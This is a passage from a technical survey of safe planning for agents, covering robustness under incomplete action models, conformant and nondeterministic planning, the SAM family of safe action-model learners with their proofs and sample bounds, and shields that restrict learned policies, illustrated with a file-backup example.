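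Even computing the robustness of a given plan is #P-complete, or as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Forty yes-or-no uncertainties give more than a trillion possible models. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, conclude that the compilation suits only small problems. Their later planner, PISA, uses the robustness measure to guide its search and handles much larger problems.

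### The chance of keeping the constraint

Robustness measures only whether the plan reaches the goal. The corresponding score for a safety constraint is the total probability of the models in which no state along the plan violates the constraint. The two scores can differ greatly.

Suppose the user wants both files deleted, and the plan is `backup(paper)`, `delete(paper)`, `backup(notes)`, `delete(notes)`. The modeler is unsure about two things. `backup` may overwrite the previous copy, with probability 0.2, and it may need a clean drive, with probability 0.1. The drive is dirty. If `backup` neither overwrites nor needs a clean drive, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the plan deletes both files and keeps a copy of each. If `backup` works but overwrites, `paper` is lost. If `backup` needs a clean drive, it does nothing, and the result depends on whether the agent continues with the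 plan.

| After a failed action, the agent | Goal reached | Constraint never broken | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries on | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| stops | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

For an agent that carries on, the plan has a robustness of 1 and a 28 per cent chance of destroying a file. Deleting both files without a backup also has a robustness of 1, so a planner that maximizes robustness alone has no reason to make backups.

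Cleaning the drive first raises the chance of achieving both to 0.8. But for an agent that stops at failures, cleaning lowers the chance of keeping the constraint from 0.82 to 0.8, because the dirty drive would sometimes have stopped the agent before it overwrote anything.

The same compilation can search for plans by either score if it includes Zaman and Neary's fluent `Valid`. Any action that breaks the constraint permanently deletes this fluent. If the goal is `Valid` alone, a plan's robustness is its chance of never breaking the constraint, and the empty plan scores 1. If `Valid` is added to the original goal, robustness is the chance of reaching that goal without ever breaking the constraint.

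Making a backup a precondition of `delete(f)` would be the wrong way to enforce the constraint here. Under the rule for failed actions, a deletion after a failed backup would then change nothing in the model, so the plan would count as safe even though the real command would delete the file.

### Plans that work in every listed case

A plan with robustness 1 works in every complete model, so its success doesn't depend on the weights. In the compiled problem, it is a *conformant plan*. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) defines a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that is a sound plan from every possible initial state.

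For example, suppose the agent has two tape drives, exactly one of which works, but doesn't know which. Backing up to a broken drive does nothing. The plan "back up to drive 1, back up to drive 2, delete" is conformant. Palacios and Geffner find such plans with a classical planner by adding fluents that mean "if t was true at the start, L is true now". After the first backup, the planner has established "if drive 1 works, the file has a copy", and after the second, the same for drive 2. An extra *merge* action combines these into "the file has a copy", since one of the drives must work. The number of conditions t used in this translation can grow exponentially, but it stays manageable in most benchmark domains. Conformant planning is still harder than classical planning, because checking even a short plan may involve exponentially many initial states.

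An agent that can observe the world can use *contingent planning*, which *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) describes as conformant planning with a model of the sensors added. The plan becomes a tree that branches on what the agent observes.

This can make the constraint certain even when the goal is not. Suppose the agent backs up both files, reads the tape's contents, and deletes only the files it finds there. If the second backup overwrote the first, the agent deletes `notes` and keeps `paper`. If the dirty drive wrote nothing, the agent deletes nothing. As long as the reading is correct, the constraint holds in all four models, whatever their weights. The chance of removing both files is still 0.72.

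A plan that covers every outcome of ten yes-or-no observations can have 1,024 branches, and *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) warns that complete plan trees can be too large for problems of practical interest. It proposes planning during execution instead. Weber and Bryce's agent, Goalie, also uses what happens during execution to resolve uncertainty about the model. If an action changes the state, for instance, the agent can rule out any possible precondition that was false when it acted. Goalie failed less often and took fewer actions when its plans accounted for the remaining uncertainty than when they ignored it. But an agent that learns during execution may learn something too late. For example, it may delete the original file before finding out that `backup` overwrites the previous copy.

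*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) applies branching to a world model learned from images. Such a model typically predicts one future, roughly the average of the possible ones. If an agent crossing ice could either get across or fall through, the averaged prediction does not show the fall. The paper's planner, CoLaP, samples several futures and compares plans by expected time to the goal. In one example, crossing takes 10 steps but has a 50 per cent chance of trapping the agent for the whole 50-step episode, so the expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, compared with 20 for a detour. In another, checking which of two doors is locked takes 2 steps but reduces the expected time from 14 to 12.

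CoLaP had the highest average success rate on nine simulated tasks. However, minimizing expected time does not enforce a safety constraint. If the chance of falling were 20 per cent, crossing the ice would take 18 steps on average, and a planner that minimized the expected number of steps would choose that route.

### Actions that can turn out differently each time

An uncertain fact about the model has one fixed answer, but the results of some actions vary from one attempt to the next. For example, a backup may fail because of a temporary network error and work a minute later. Planners usually handle such *nondeterministic* actions with a policy instead of a fixed plan. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) distinguish three kinds of solution in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*.

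| Solution | What it offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some combination of outcomes leads to the goal | Use a command that moves the file to tape but sometimes loses it |
| Strong | Every combination of outcomes leads to the goal | Try drive 1; if it fails, use drive 2, which never fails; then delete |
| Strong cyclic | The goal stays reachable from every state the policy can lead to | Repeat the backup until it succeeds, then delete |

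The strong cyclic policy could in principle repeat the backup forever. A *fairness* assumption rules this out. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines it precisely: if a run visits a state infinitely often, each possible result of the policy's action there must follow infinitely often. Under this assumption, a strong cyclic policy always reaches the goal. A strong policy doesn't need the assumption, because it reaches the goal even if an adversary picks every outcome.

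The fairness assumption is reasonable for temporary network errors but false for a write-protected tape, where every attempt fails for the same reason. If the model treats that failure as chance, the agent will retry indefinitely. Rodriguez and colleagues' planner lets the modeler declare which actions are fair and which are adversarial, but the modeler still has to know which kind each action is.

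Safety constraints do not need the fairness assumption, because a run that breaks a constraint does so after finitely many steps, and fairness restricts only infinite runs. Schmalz and Jain (2026) make the same point in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* about an imagined opponent who chooses the outcomes. The opponent wants to reach a bad state, so it gains nothing from looping. For example, if a tape is write-protected, an agent that repeats a backup until it succeeds before deleting the original will never free any space, but it will not lose the file either, as long as the backup program reports failures correctly.

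Sometimes no strong policy exists, but a *best-effort* policy always does. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) presents a planner that finds best-effort policies. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well against every behavior of the environment and better against some. A best-effort policy follows a strong policy from any state that has one, and otherwise a weak one. Finding either a strong or a best-effort policy is EXPTIME-complete, so every correct algorithm takes exponential time on some problems.

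Best effort is a risky standard for a safety constraint. If the goal is to free space without losing anything, and the only command that frees space sometimes loses the file, a best-effort policy runs that command because it might achieve the goal.

### Weights and unlisted errors

The robustness figure is only as accurate as the weights. In the eight-model example, it equals 1 − w/2, where w is the modeler's probability that a₁ needs p₁, and the calculation doesn't show whether 0.5 or 0.9 is the better guess for w. Observed frequencies can sometimes replace such guesses, as in the uncertainty sets that some shields estimate from samples. The figure can also depend on assuming that the doubts are independent. In the plan with two backups, the chance that neither doubt is real is 0.72 if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8 if they are related.

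The calculation assigns probability zero to any error that nobody listed. If the backup program also ejects the cartridge, and the list of possible errors omits this, even a plan with robustness 1 can fail. Conformant and strong plans have the same weakness, because they are guaranteed to work only in the cases the model includes. If a modeler thinks the list has a 95 per cent chance of including everything relevant, a plan with robustness 0.8 has a guaranteed success probability of only 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

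*Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes a method meant to recover fluents that are missing from a robot's model by watching a human teacher. In the paper's example, a robot delivers objects from a 3D printer, but its model has no fluent for temperature. The teacher applies coolant to a hot object before delivering it. This step is pointless in the robot's model, but the robot assumes the teacher never wastes a step, so it concludes that the model is missing something. It then searches for the smallest additions that would make all the teacher's plans optimal. Usually several candidate models fit, and the robot looks for a plan that is robust across them.

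In tests on two planning domains, plans made with the incomplete models always failed, while plans made after this *domain concretization* always succeeded. The perfect score is partly due to the test setup, because the researchers supplied enough demonstrations for each model to reach it. With three fluents missing, the search took about seven hours in one domain. The method also can't detect a missing fluent unless its absence makes some demonstration look wasteful or impossible. For example, if the teacher only ever delivers cool objects, the robot can't learn from the demonstrations that temperature matters, and it will deliver hot objects without coolant.

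## Learning action models that are safe to plan with

A modeler can only list doubts that occur to them. The alternative is to learn the action model from records of past runs, such as logs of an operator backing up and deleting files, and to make the cautious assumption wherever the records leave a question open. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) shows how to do this so that every plan found with the learned model will work, given some assumptions about the actions and the records. Stern and Juba had in mind agents for which a failed action would be unacceptable, such as nano-robots delivering drugs inside a patient's body.

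Their method learned about each combination of an action and its objects separately. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended it to actions with parameters, such as `backup(f)`, and called the result SAM (safe action model) learning. In their definition, a model M′ is safe with respect to the real model M if, for every state s and action a,

if pre_M′(a) ⊆ s, then pre_M(a) ⊆ s and a_M′(s) = a_M(s)

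Here pre_M(a) is the set of preconditions of a in model M, and a_M(s) is the state that M predicts after a is taken in s. This is the earlier condition on safe models, written for actions with only one possible result. A state now contains a literal for every fluent, so it includes ¬`backed_up(paper)` if `paper` has no backup.

A model that merely agrees with the records is much easier to find. Juba and colleagues point out that a model with all the right effects and no preconditions agrees with every recorded run, because the records contain only actions that worked. A planner using that model could produce a plan that backs up files with the drive switched off.

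### Three rules and three backups

Each step in the records gives a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Three rules follow from the way actions work:

1. If a literal is false in s, it is not a precondition of a.
2. If a literal is false in s′, it is not an effect of a.
3. If a literal is false in s and true in s′, it is an effect of a.

SAM starts by assuming that actions have no effects and that each one requires every literal, including contradictory pairs such as `exists(f)` and ¬`exists(f)`, so the model initially permits no actions. SAM then goes through the records, removing preconditions by rule 1 and adding effects by rule 3. It doesn't need rule 2 because the list of effects starts empty.

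Suppose the log contains three backups, and that the vocabulary consists of `exists(f)`, `backed_up(f)`, `compressed(f)` and `tape_online`. That makes eight literals.

| Recorded action | State before it | Preconditions left | Effects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | All eight literals | None |
| `backup(paper)` | `paper` exists, is compressed and has no backup; drive online | `exists(f)`, `tape_online`, `compressed(f)`, ¬`backed_up(f)` | `backed_up(f)` |
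| `backup(notes)` | `notes` exists, is not compressed and has no backup; drive online | `exists(f)`, `tape_online`, ¬`backed_up(f)` | `backed_up(f)` |
| `backup(paper)` again | `paper` exists, is compressed and has a backup; drive online | `exists(f)`, `tape_online` | `backed_up(f)` |

After the first record, the model has two unnecessary preconditions. The second record removes `compressed(f)`, but ¬`backed_up(f)` will stay until somebody backs up the same file twice, no matter how many new files the operator backs up. Until then, the planner cannot plan a second backup of any file, though every plan it finds will work. After the third record, the learned model of `backup(f)` matches the real one.

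SAM can apply the record about `notes` to `paper` because it replaces the file's name with the parameter f. Stern and Juba's original method would treat `backup(paper)` and `backup(notes)` as unrelated actions, and would keep `exists(notes)` as a precondition of `backup(paper)` until somebody backed up `paper` when `notes` did not exist.

Replacing names with parameters only works if each parameter stands for a different object. Suppose an action `merge(f, g)` appears in the log as `merge(paper, paper)`, and afterwards `paper` is compressed. The action may compress its first file, its second, or both. Juba and colleagues' extended version records this as "`compressed(f)` or `compressed(g)` is an effect" and permits `merge` only when both parameters name the same file or both files are already compressed, because the result is then the same in every case. A later record in which `merge(paper,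 notes)` leaves `notes` uncompressed would show that `merge` compresses only its first file. Expressing such partial knowledge as ordinary actions can take exponential time.

### Why the plans work

The proof that SAM's models are safe begins with two facts that hold throughout the run of the algorithm:

pre(a) ⊇ the real preconditions of a, and eff(a) ⊆ the real effects of a

Both facts are true at the start, when pre(a) contains every literal and eff(a) contains none. Rule 1 removes only literals that were false when the action worked, so it never removes a real precondition. Rule 3 adds only literals that the action has just made true. Both facts therefore stay true, and whenever the learned model permits an action, the real one does too.

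The learned model may still lack a real effect, which was one of the most dangerous errors in a hand-written model. If it lacks the effect l, then l was true before every recorded use of the action, because otherwise rule 3 would have identified it as an effect. Rule 1 therefore never removed l from the preconditions, so the learned model permits the action only when l is already true. Making l true again changes nothing, so the predicted state is still correct.

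For example, if the log contained only the repeated backup of `paper`, SAM would learn that `backup(f)` requires `f` to have a backup already and has no effect. This model is useless, but no plan made with it can fail.

Juba and colleagues also prove that SAM is no more restrictive than safety requires. If a literal remains among the learned preconditions, it was true every time the action worked, so a world in which it really is a precondition would have produced the same records. A model without that precondition would be unsafe in that world. After the first backup, for example, the log is still consistent with a tape drive that accepts only compressed files. Taken literally, the theorem covers every safe model that agrees with the records, including the real model, which often permits more than SAM's. The argument actually shows that no learner can permit more than SAM and still guarantee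 safety from the records alone.

### How many records are enough

The safety guarantee holds for any number of records, even none. More records only make the model more useful. Suppose that the recorded runs and the future tasks come from the same probability distribution. Juba and colleagues show that with

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

recorded runs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned model can solve all but a share ε of future solvable tasks. N counts the ways to fill a fluent's parameters with an action's parameters, summed over all pairs of a fluent and an action.

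The proof uses a union bound. If a model blocks more than a share ε of runs, the probability that it blocks none of m runs is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 3²ᴺ possible models, since each of the N literals can be positive, negative or absent, both as a precondition and as an effect. Setting 3²ᴺ · e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives the formula.

With four fluents and the two actions `backup(f)` and `delete(f)`, each fluent can be matched to each action's parameters in one way, so N = 8. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 412 runs, regardless of how many files the disk holds. Stern and Juba's bound for the original method grows with the number of objects, and for twenty files it is about 79,000 runs.

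In practice, SAM needs far fewer runs. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from the planning competitions, feeding it the steps of solved problems one at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the real one. A single run was enough in eleven domains, and Parking needed two. FAMA, a leading learner without a safety guarantee, also recovered every model but never needed fewer steps than SAM. On the largest Floortile problem, FAMA needed 52 steps and SAM needed 16.

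The researchers could stop at the right moment because they had the real model to compare with. A deployed agent does not have that model, so it cannot tell whether a remaining precondition is real or unnecessary. The researchers also chose only domains in which different parameters always stand for different objects.

### Preconditions with numbers

Some preconditions are numeric. For example, a backup needs enough free space on the tape. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extended SAM to such conditions. Its algorithm, N-SAM, assumes that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities and that effects are linear functions. N-SAM treats the numeric values before each successful use of an action as a point. It permits the action only when the current values lie inside the *convex hull* of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains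 them all.

Suppose the log shows three successful backups: a 1-gigabyte file with 2 gigabytes free, a 1-gigabyte file with 10 free, and a 5-gigabyte file with 10 free. The hull is a triangle, and the learned conditions are

size ≥ 1, free ≤ 10 and free ≥ 2 · size

The model permits backing up a 2-gigabyte file with 8 gigabytes free. It forbids backing up a 3-gigabyte file with 4 gigabytes free, although the file would fit, and it forbids any backup to a tape with 20 gigabytes free. The hull is safe because the states that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a convex set, so if that set contains the three points, it contains the whole triangle.

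The true condition here is size ≤ free, which cannot be learned with both guarantees. Mordoch and colleagues use older results from learning theory to show that for inequalities between two variables, no safe learner can be guaranteed to solve most future tasks after any fixed number of examples. This guarantee is possible when each inequality involves only one variable, such as "at least 5 gigabytes free".

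N-SAM also leaves out an action until it has seen enough independent examples of it, at least one more than the number of numeric variables. An improved version, N-SAM\*, works in fewer dimensions when the examples don't span the full space, so a single example makes an action usable in at least one state. Provably, no safe learner can permit more from the same data. In the Zenotravel domain, when models were learned from only a few recorded runs, planners solved 75 per cent of test problems with N-SAM\* models and none with N-SAM models.

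They compared both algorithms with PlanMiner, which fits formulas to the data without a safety guarantee. The table shows results with the most training data available in each domain. An action counts as possible if the real model permits it.

| Domain | Possible actions that N-SAM\* permits | Possible actions that PlanMiner permits | Test problems where PlanMiner's model gave a plan that could not be executed |
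|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 64% | 100% | 31% |
| Depots | 36% | 100% | 4% |
| Farmland | 35% | 90% | 75% |
| Rovers | 44% | 86% | 36% |
| Sailing | 31% | 100% | 100% |

Every plan made with N-SAM or N-SAM\* could be executed. Permitting fewer actions did not always reduce the number of problems solved, because a planner needs only one plan that reaches the goal. Planners solved more problems with the safe models in Counters, Farmland and Sailing, and mostly fewer in Depots and Rovers. In Zenotravel, PlanMiner learned that refueling adds a full tank to the fuel already on board instead of filling the tank, and planners using that model found almost all the test problems unsolvable.

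Some superfluous preconditions never go away because of how the records were produced. In a Minecraft domain where the goal is to make a pogo stick, every run ended as soon as the agent had one, so N-SAM learned not having a pogo stick as a precondition of every action.

Rounding errors weaken the guarantee. If each predicted number can be off by up to ε and plans have at most ℓ steps, the total error can reach ℓ · ε. Mordoch and colleagues show that plans can still be executed if every recorded state lies at least that far inside the real boundary, but even then the guarantee doesn't cover goals that involve numbers.

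### Effects that occur only sometimes

In an earlier example, `backup(notes)` overwrites the copy of `paper`, but only if the tape is at its beginning. Basic SAM cannot represent this effect, both because the effect is conditional and because it concerns a file that is not a parameter of the action. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) presents Conditional-SAM, an algorithm that can handle conditional effects, including effects on every object that meets a condition.

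For each possible result of an action, the algorithm keeps a list of the conditions that could trigger that result, and shortens the list as it processes more records. It permits the action if the result already holds, or if none of the listed conditions holds, because then the result cannot occur. If the action has produced the result in any record, the algorithm also permits the action when all the listed conditions hold, because then the result is certain.

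Suppose the operator has always wound the tape forward before a backup, and the older copies survived. "The tape is at its beginning" remains a possible trigger for losing them, because nobody has observed a backup made there. The learned model therefore forbids a backup at the beginning of the tape as long as another file has a copy to lose. This is how Conditional-SAM protects the last copy of `paper`, even though no copy was lost in the observations it learned from.

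The user must state in advance n, the largest number of literals in any condition. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with n. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can avoid this, because any n facts that have not yet occurred together might trigger a new result. They also assume that each result of an action has only one condition.

In tests on six domains, planners using the learned models solved every test problem in three domains. They solved 25 per cent in Citycar, 16 per cent in Briefcase (19 per cent according to the paper's text) and none in Nurikabe, where conditions have up to three literals. The Citycar and Briefcase models permitted at least 99 per cent of the possible actions, so they had been learned well. The planners ran out of time or memory, and the researchers attribute this to the complicated preconditions that the algorithm produces.

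### Hidden facts, joint actions and chance

All these methods assume that the log records every fluent before and after every action. Le, Juba and Stern (2024) drop this assumption in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*. They first show that if the log never records the value of some fluent, a safe model cannot permit any action, because any action might require that fluent to be true, or to be false.

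The simpler algorithm, PI-SAM, learns about a literal from a step only if the log records its value both before and after. A literal that was false before a successful action cannot be a precondition, even if its value afterward is hidden. But it might be an effect, so removing it from the preconditions would permit the action in states where the model could predict the wrong result.

If the log records each relevant value both before and after an action with probability at least η, the bound on the number of runs grows by a factor of 1/η. When each value is visible 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, η is 0.09, so the factor is about 11. At 10 per cent visibility, the factor is 100. The experiments closely match this. To learn the preconditions in the Sokoban domain, the algorithm needed 6 steps with full visibility, 55 at 30 per cent and 563 at 10 per cent.

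A second algorithm, EPI-SAM, also uses facts such as "one of these two actions wrote the copy, but it's unclear which". It passes them to a conformant planner, which looks for a plan that works in either case. Le and colleagues prove that no safe method can solve more problems from the same records.

When several agents act at once, even a complete log may not show which action caused a change. If one agent runs `backup(paper)` while another runs `verify(paper)`, and `paper` then has a backup, either action may have created it. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, May 2026) presents two algorithms for this problem. MA-SAM combines records to identify the responsible action. When the records are not enough to identify it, MA-SAM+ adds a joint action, such as "back up and verify together", whose effects are known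 even though each agent's contribution is not.

Both algorithms assume that simultaneous actions don't interfere with one another. They performed at least as well as a version of SAM that ignores all records of simultaneous actions. The paper also proves that the number of records any safe learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For a single agent, the same proof shows that the original SAM needs as few records as possible, up to constant factors. These results don't cover unlogged actions, such as a colleague switching off the drive.

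SAM also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) allows results to vary by chance, provided each action has only a few possible sets of effects. For example, a backup might either write the copy and update the tape's index, or do neither. Earlier work assumed that chance affects each fluent independently, which would wrongly predict copies without index entries. Deng and Juba's algorithm needs only polynomial time and data when the number of possible results has a fixed limit. It permits actions only where its model of the chances is accurate, so a planner can work out a plan's risk of failure, though the plan may still fail.

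### Learning from failures

The records discussed so far contain only successes. If failure is acceptable, an agent can also learn by trying actions out. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this called NOAM. It maintains a safe model, learned with N-SAM\*, and an optimistic one, which permits an action unless past failures suggest it won't work. For each new task, the agent first looks for a plan with the safe model. If there is none, it tries the optimistic model, and if that fails too, it explores by taking actions that are likely to be informative. After fewer than 100 tasks, the learned models could solve most test problems in all nine domains.

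Failures improve only the optimistic model. For numeric preconditions, the convex hull of the states where the action succeeded is provably the best safe choice, however many failures the agent has seen. A failure shows that some condition was not met, not that the action would work in a state outside the hull.

The same holds for true-or-false fluents, as Stern and Juba's bounds make clear. For an action a, with the intersections and the union taken over all its successful records,

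∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

After the first two backups in the example, the preconditions of `backup(f)` could be any subset of `exists(f)`, `tape_online` and ¬`backed_up(f)`. SAM takes the longest possible list of preconditions and the shortest possible list of effects.

Aineto and Scala's method keeps the whole range of models between two bounds, known as a *version space*. One bound is the safe model, and the other is an over-approximation, which permits an action wherever it might work. Failures tighten the over-approximation. If `backup(paper)` fails with the drive offline while the other two conditions hold, `tape_online` must be a real precondition. The safe model already required it, so its plans stay the same. But the over-approximation no longer permits backups with the drive offline, so the planner can now prove that some tasks are impossible. With both models,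 an agent can make plans that are sure to work, refuse tasks that are sure to be impossible, and see which questions are still open.

Trial and error is a poor way to learn which actions cause harm. NOAM assumes that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can learn from a failed backup without doing damage. But if the agent tries `delete(paper)` and destroys the only copy, NOAM records a success in both models because the command worked.

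### Learning the fluents as well

SAM needs somebody to supply the fluents and report their values. LatPlan and ROSAME-I, which combine neural networks with symbolic planning, learn action models from images instead, so they can be used where no sensors report facts like "the drive is online". Language models can also write action models from a description. Such a model may be good on average, but it comes with no proof that a particular plan made with it will work.

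A neural network could read the fluents from images and pass them to SAM, but a single wrong reading can make the learned model unsafe. If the network misreads the drive as offline during one successful backup, rule 1 removes `tape_online` from the preconditions. SAM never adds a precondition back, so later correct readings would not repair the model. Juba and colleagues expect that the method can be adapted to random errors that occur at a known rate, though the model would then be safe only with high probability. If errors occur at different, unknown rates for different fluents and the world itself is partly random, they think that learning a safe model is impossible.

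### Testing the guarantee

SAM's guarantee also depends on its assumption that an action's preconditions are joined by "and". Suppose that there are two tape drives and a backup works if at least one is online, so the real precondition contains an "or". If the log contains one backup with only drive 1 online and another with only drive 2 online, Rule 1 removes both drives from the preconditions, and the learned model permits backups with both drives offline. Juba and colleagues show how to allow for alternatives of up to k literals, but the main term of the sample bound is then raised to the k-th power.

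A missing fluent can do more damage. Suppose again that the tape is write-protected, but the backup program reports success without writing anything. The log shows some backups that produced a copy and one that did not. Rule 3 implies that `backed_up(f)` is an effect of `backup(f)`, while rule 2 implies that it isn't. This contradiction proves that one of the assumptions is false, but the basic algorithm never applies rule 2, so it doesn't detect the contradiction. It learns that a backup always produces a copy, and a planner may then delete the original. Adding rule 2 as a check would take little computation and would catch this case, but only if the log contains a failed backup.

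If we add a fluent for write protection but no sensor for it, then by Le and colleagues' result, a safe model would permit no action at all. A fact that is never recorded in the log therefore restricts which actions the model permits only if the vocabulary includes that fact.

If the fluents, the observations and the form of the actions are all correct, the planner predicts exactly the states that occur, as far as the fluents describe them. A plan that satisfies a safety constraint written in those fluents therefore also satisfies it when executed. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues give this as one reason for calling such models safe.

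The records omit any harm that no fluent describes. If the operator has copied confidential letters to the shared tape, the records list those copies as successful backups, and SAM learns an action model that permits more of them.

Learned preconditions can also protect the user by accident. If the operator has only deleted files that had a backup, SAM keeps `backed_up(f)` as a precondition of `delete(f)`, so the learned model enforces the disk constraint even though nobody has stated it. But this precondition reflects the operator's habits, not how the delete command works, and SAM removes it once the log includes a single scratch file deleted without a backup. A planner asked only to free disk space may then delete `paper`, unless somebody has stated the constraint separately.

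## Shields that restrict a learned policy

A safe action model helps an agent that plans by searching, but a neural policy outputs an action for the current state without searching. Researchers have proved whole runs safe only for small networks. A *shield* is a component, computed from a formal model, that removes unsafe actions from the policy's choices while the agent runs, so the network itself doesn't need to be analyzed. The shield's guarantee, like a validator's, doesn't depend on where the choices come from, so it covers even a policy that is still learning by trial and error.

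### A harmless action that leads to a dead end

In the original disk model, checking one action at a time was enough because only the agent's own deletions could break the constraint, so an agent that stopped was safe. Once the world can change by itself, stopping no longer guarantees safety, and checking one action at a time is no longer enough.

Suppose the disk has ten slots, each holding one file. Each hour the agent takes one action, and then at most one new file arrives. A file that arrives when the disk is full is lost, which the constraint forbids. The agent can `wait`, `backup` two files to tape, or `delete` the two files it has just backed up. It must delete them before backing up more. The agent earns a reward for leaving the tape drive idle, so its policy favors waiting.

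| Free slots | Two files backed up | Actions that cannot lose a file this hour | Actions the shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | none | the agent never gets here |
| 0 | yes | `delete` | `delete` |
| 1 | no | `wait`, `backup` | `backup` |
| 1 | yes | `wait`, `delete` | `wait`, `delete` |
| 2 or more | no | `wait`, `backup` | `wait`, `backup` |
| 2 or more | yes | `wait`, `delete` | `wait`, `delete` |

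The important row has one free slot and no backups. Waiting does no harm this hour, because a new file would still fit. But if one arrived, the disk would be full with nothing ready to delete, and a file arriving in the next hour would be lost whatever the agent did. A one-step check, such as a rule-based monitor that checks each tool call separately, permits `wait` and detects the danger an hour too late. The shield permits only `backup`. If a file arrives that hour, the disk is full, but the agent can delete two files before the next one comes.

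### Solving the game

Alshiekh and colleagues compute such tables automatically from two automata. The *safety automaton* tracks the constraint, like the automata that compilers add to planning problems. The other automaton, an abstraction of the environment, reads the agent's actions and coarse observations, such as "one slot free". It rejects a run if something happens that the modeler excluded, such as two arrivals in an hour. It needs no probabilities, but it must over-approximate the real environment.

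Combining the automata gives a *safety game*, in which the environment chooses what happens next and the agent chooses its actions. The agent wins if the run never breaks the constraint. The *winning region* W contains the states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. The standard way to find it is to work backwards:

1. Start with all states in which the constraint still holds.
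2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

In the example, step 2 removes the state with no free slots and no backups. The next round removes nothing, so the other states form W. The shield permits an action if and only if all its possible results lie in W. Every state in W has at least one such action, so an agent that starts in W can always act and never leaves W.

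Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did afterward.

The computation needed to produce a shield depends on the abstraction and the constraint, not on the size of the policy. The game for the water tank had 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second. In a driving simulation, computing the shield took two seconds. The car with the shield never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. For one family of simulated grid worlds, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the formal model automatically, so the user never has to look at it.

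A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that can't be retrained, because it requires no changes to the policy. If the policy is still learning, the designer can penalize it for each replaced action or give it the reward from the replacement. Neither option ensures that the final policy avoids unsafe actions on its own, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

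### Learning the model along the way

Often nobody has a correct abstraction to start from. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn an abstraction while the agent trains. Their program stores the observed runs as a tree and merges states that seem to behave alike, which produces a small automaton. At regular intervals, it computes a new shield from this automaton. Merging lets the shield block some actions that the agent has never tried, because they resemble actions that went wrong.

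Waga and colleagues prove that their dynamic shield guarantees safety if the learned model is an abstraction of the real system, meaning that it covers every sequence of events that can occur and predicts the right output for each. Early in training, the model does not meet this condition because it has gaps wherever the agent has not been. The shield treats actions in these gaps as safe, since otherwise the agent could hardly explore. It therefore usually cannot prevent a harm until the agent has encountered that harm or something like it. SAM, by contrast, forbids any action that the records do not show to work.

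The shield reduced violations during training in all seven test environments, but it did not eliminate them. In a car-racing game, the number of bad episodes fell by about 77 per cent. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The final controller in that grid world was safe in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent for one trained without a shield.

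A neural network can also serve as the model. The method in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) simulates many possible futures in a learned world model and switches to a cautious backup policy if too many of them are unsafe. Its guarantee requires the network's predictions to be close to the truth in every state. For an error of at most 0.05 over 30 steps, the permitted divergence (a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions) is about 0.0000014 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. In one navigation task, the best version of their method had about 9,400 violations during training, compared with 25,000 for a method without a shield.

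### Spending a risk budget

If every useful action carries some small risk, a shield that tolerates no risk blocks nearly everything. The natural alternative is to limit the total risk, for example by requiring that the probability of ever losing a file be at most 5 per cent. Many probabilistic shields instead limit the risk of each action separately, and the small risks then add up to more than the overall limit.

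Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this difficulty is fundamental. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with one fatal action and one harmless one, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. When the agent is in one room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. It must therefore either block some safe policies or let an unsafe one through.

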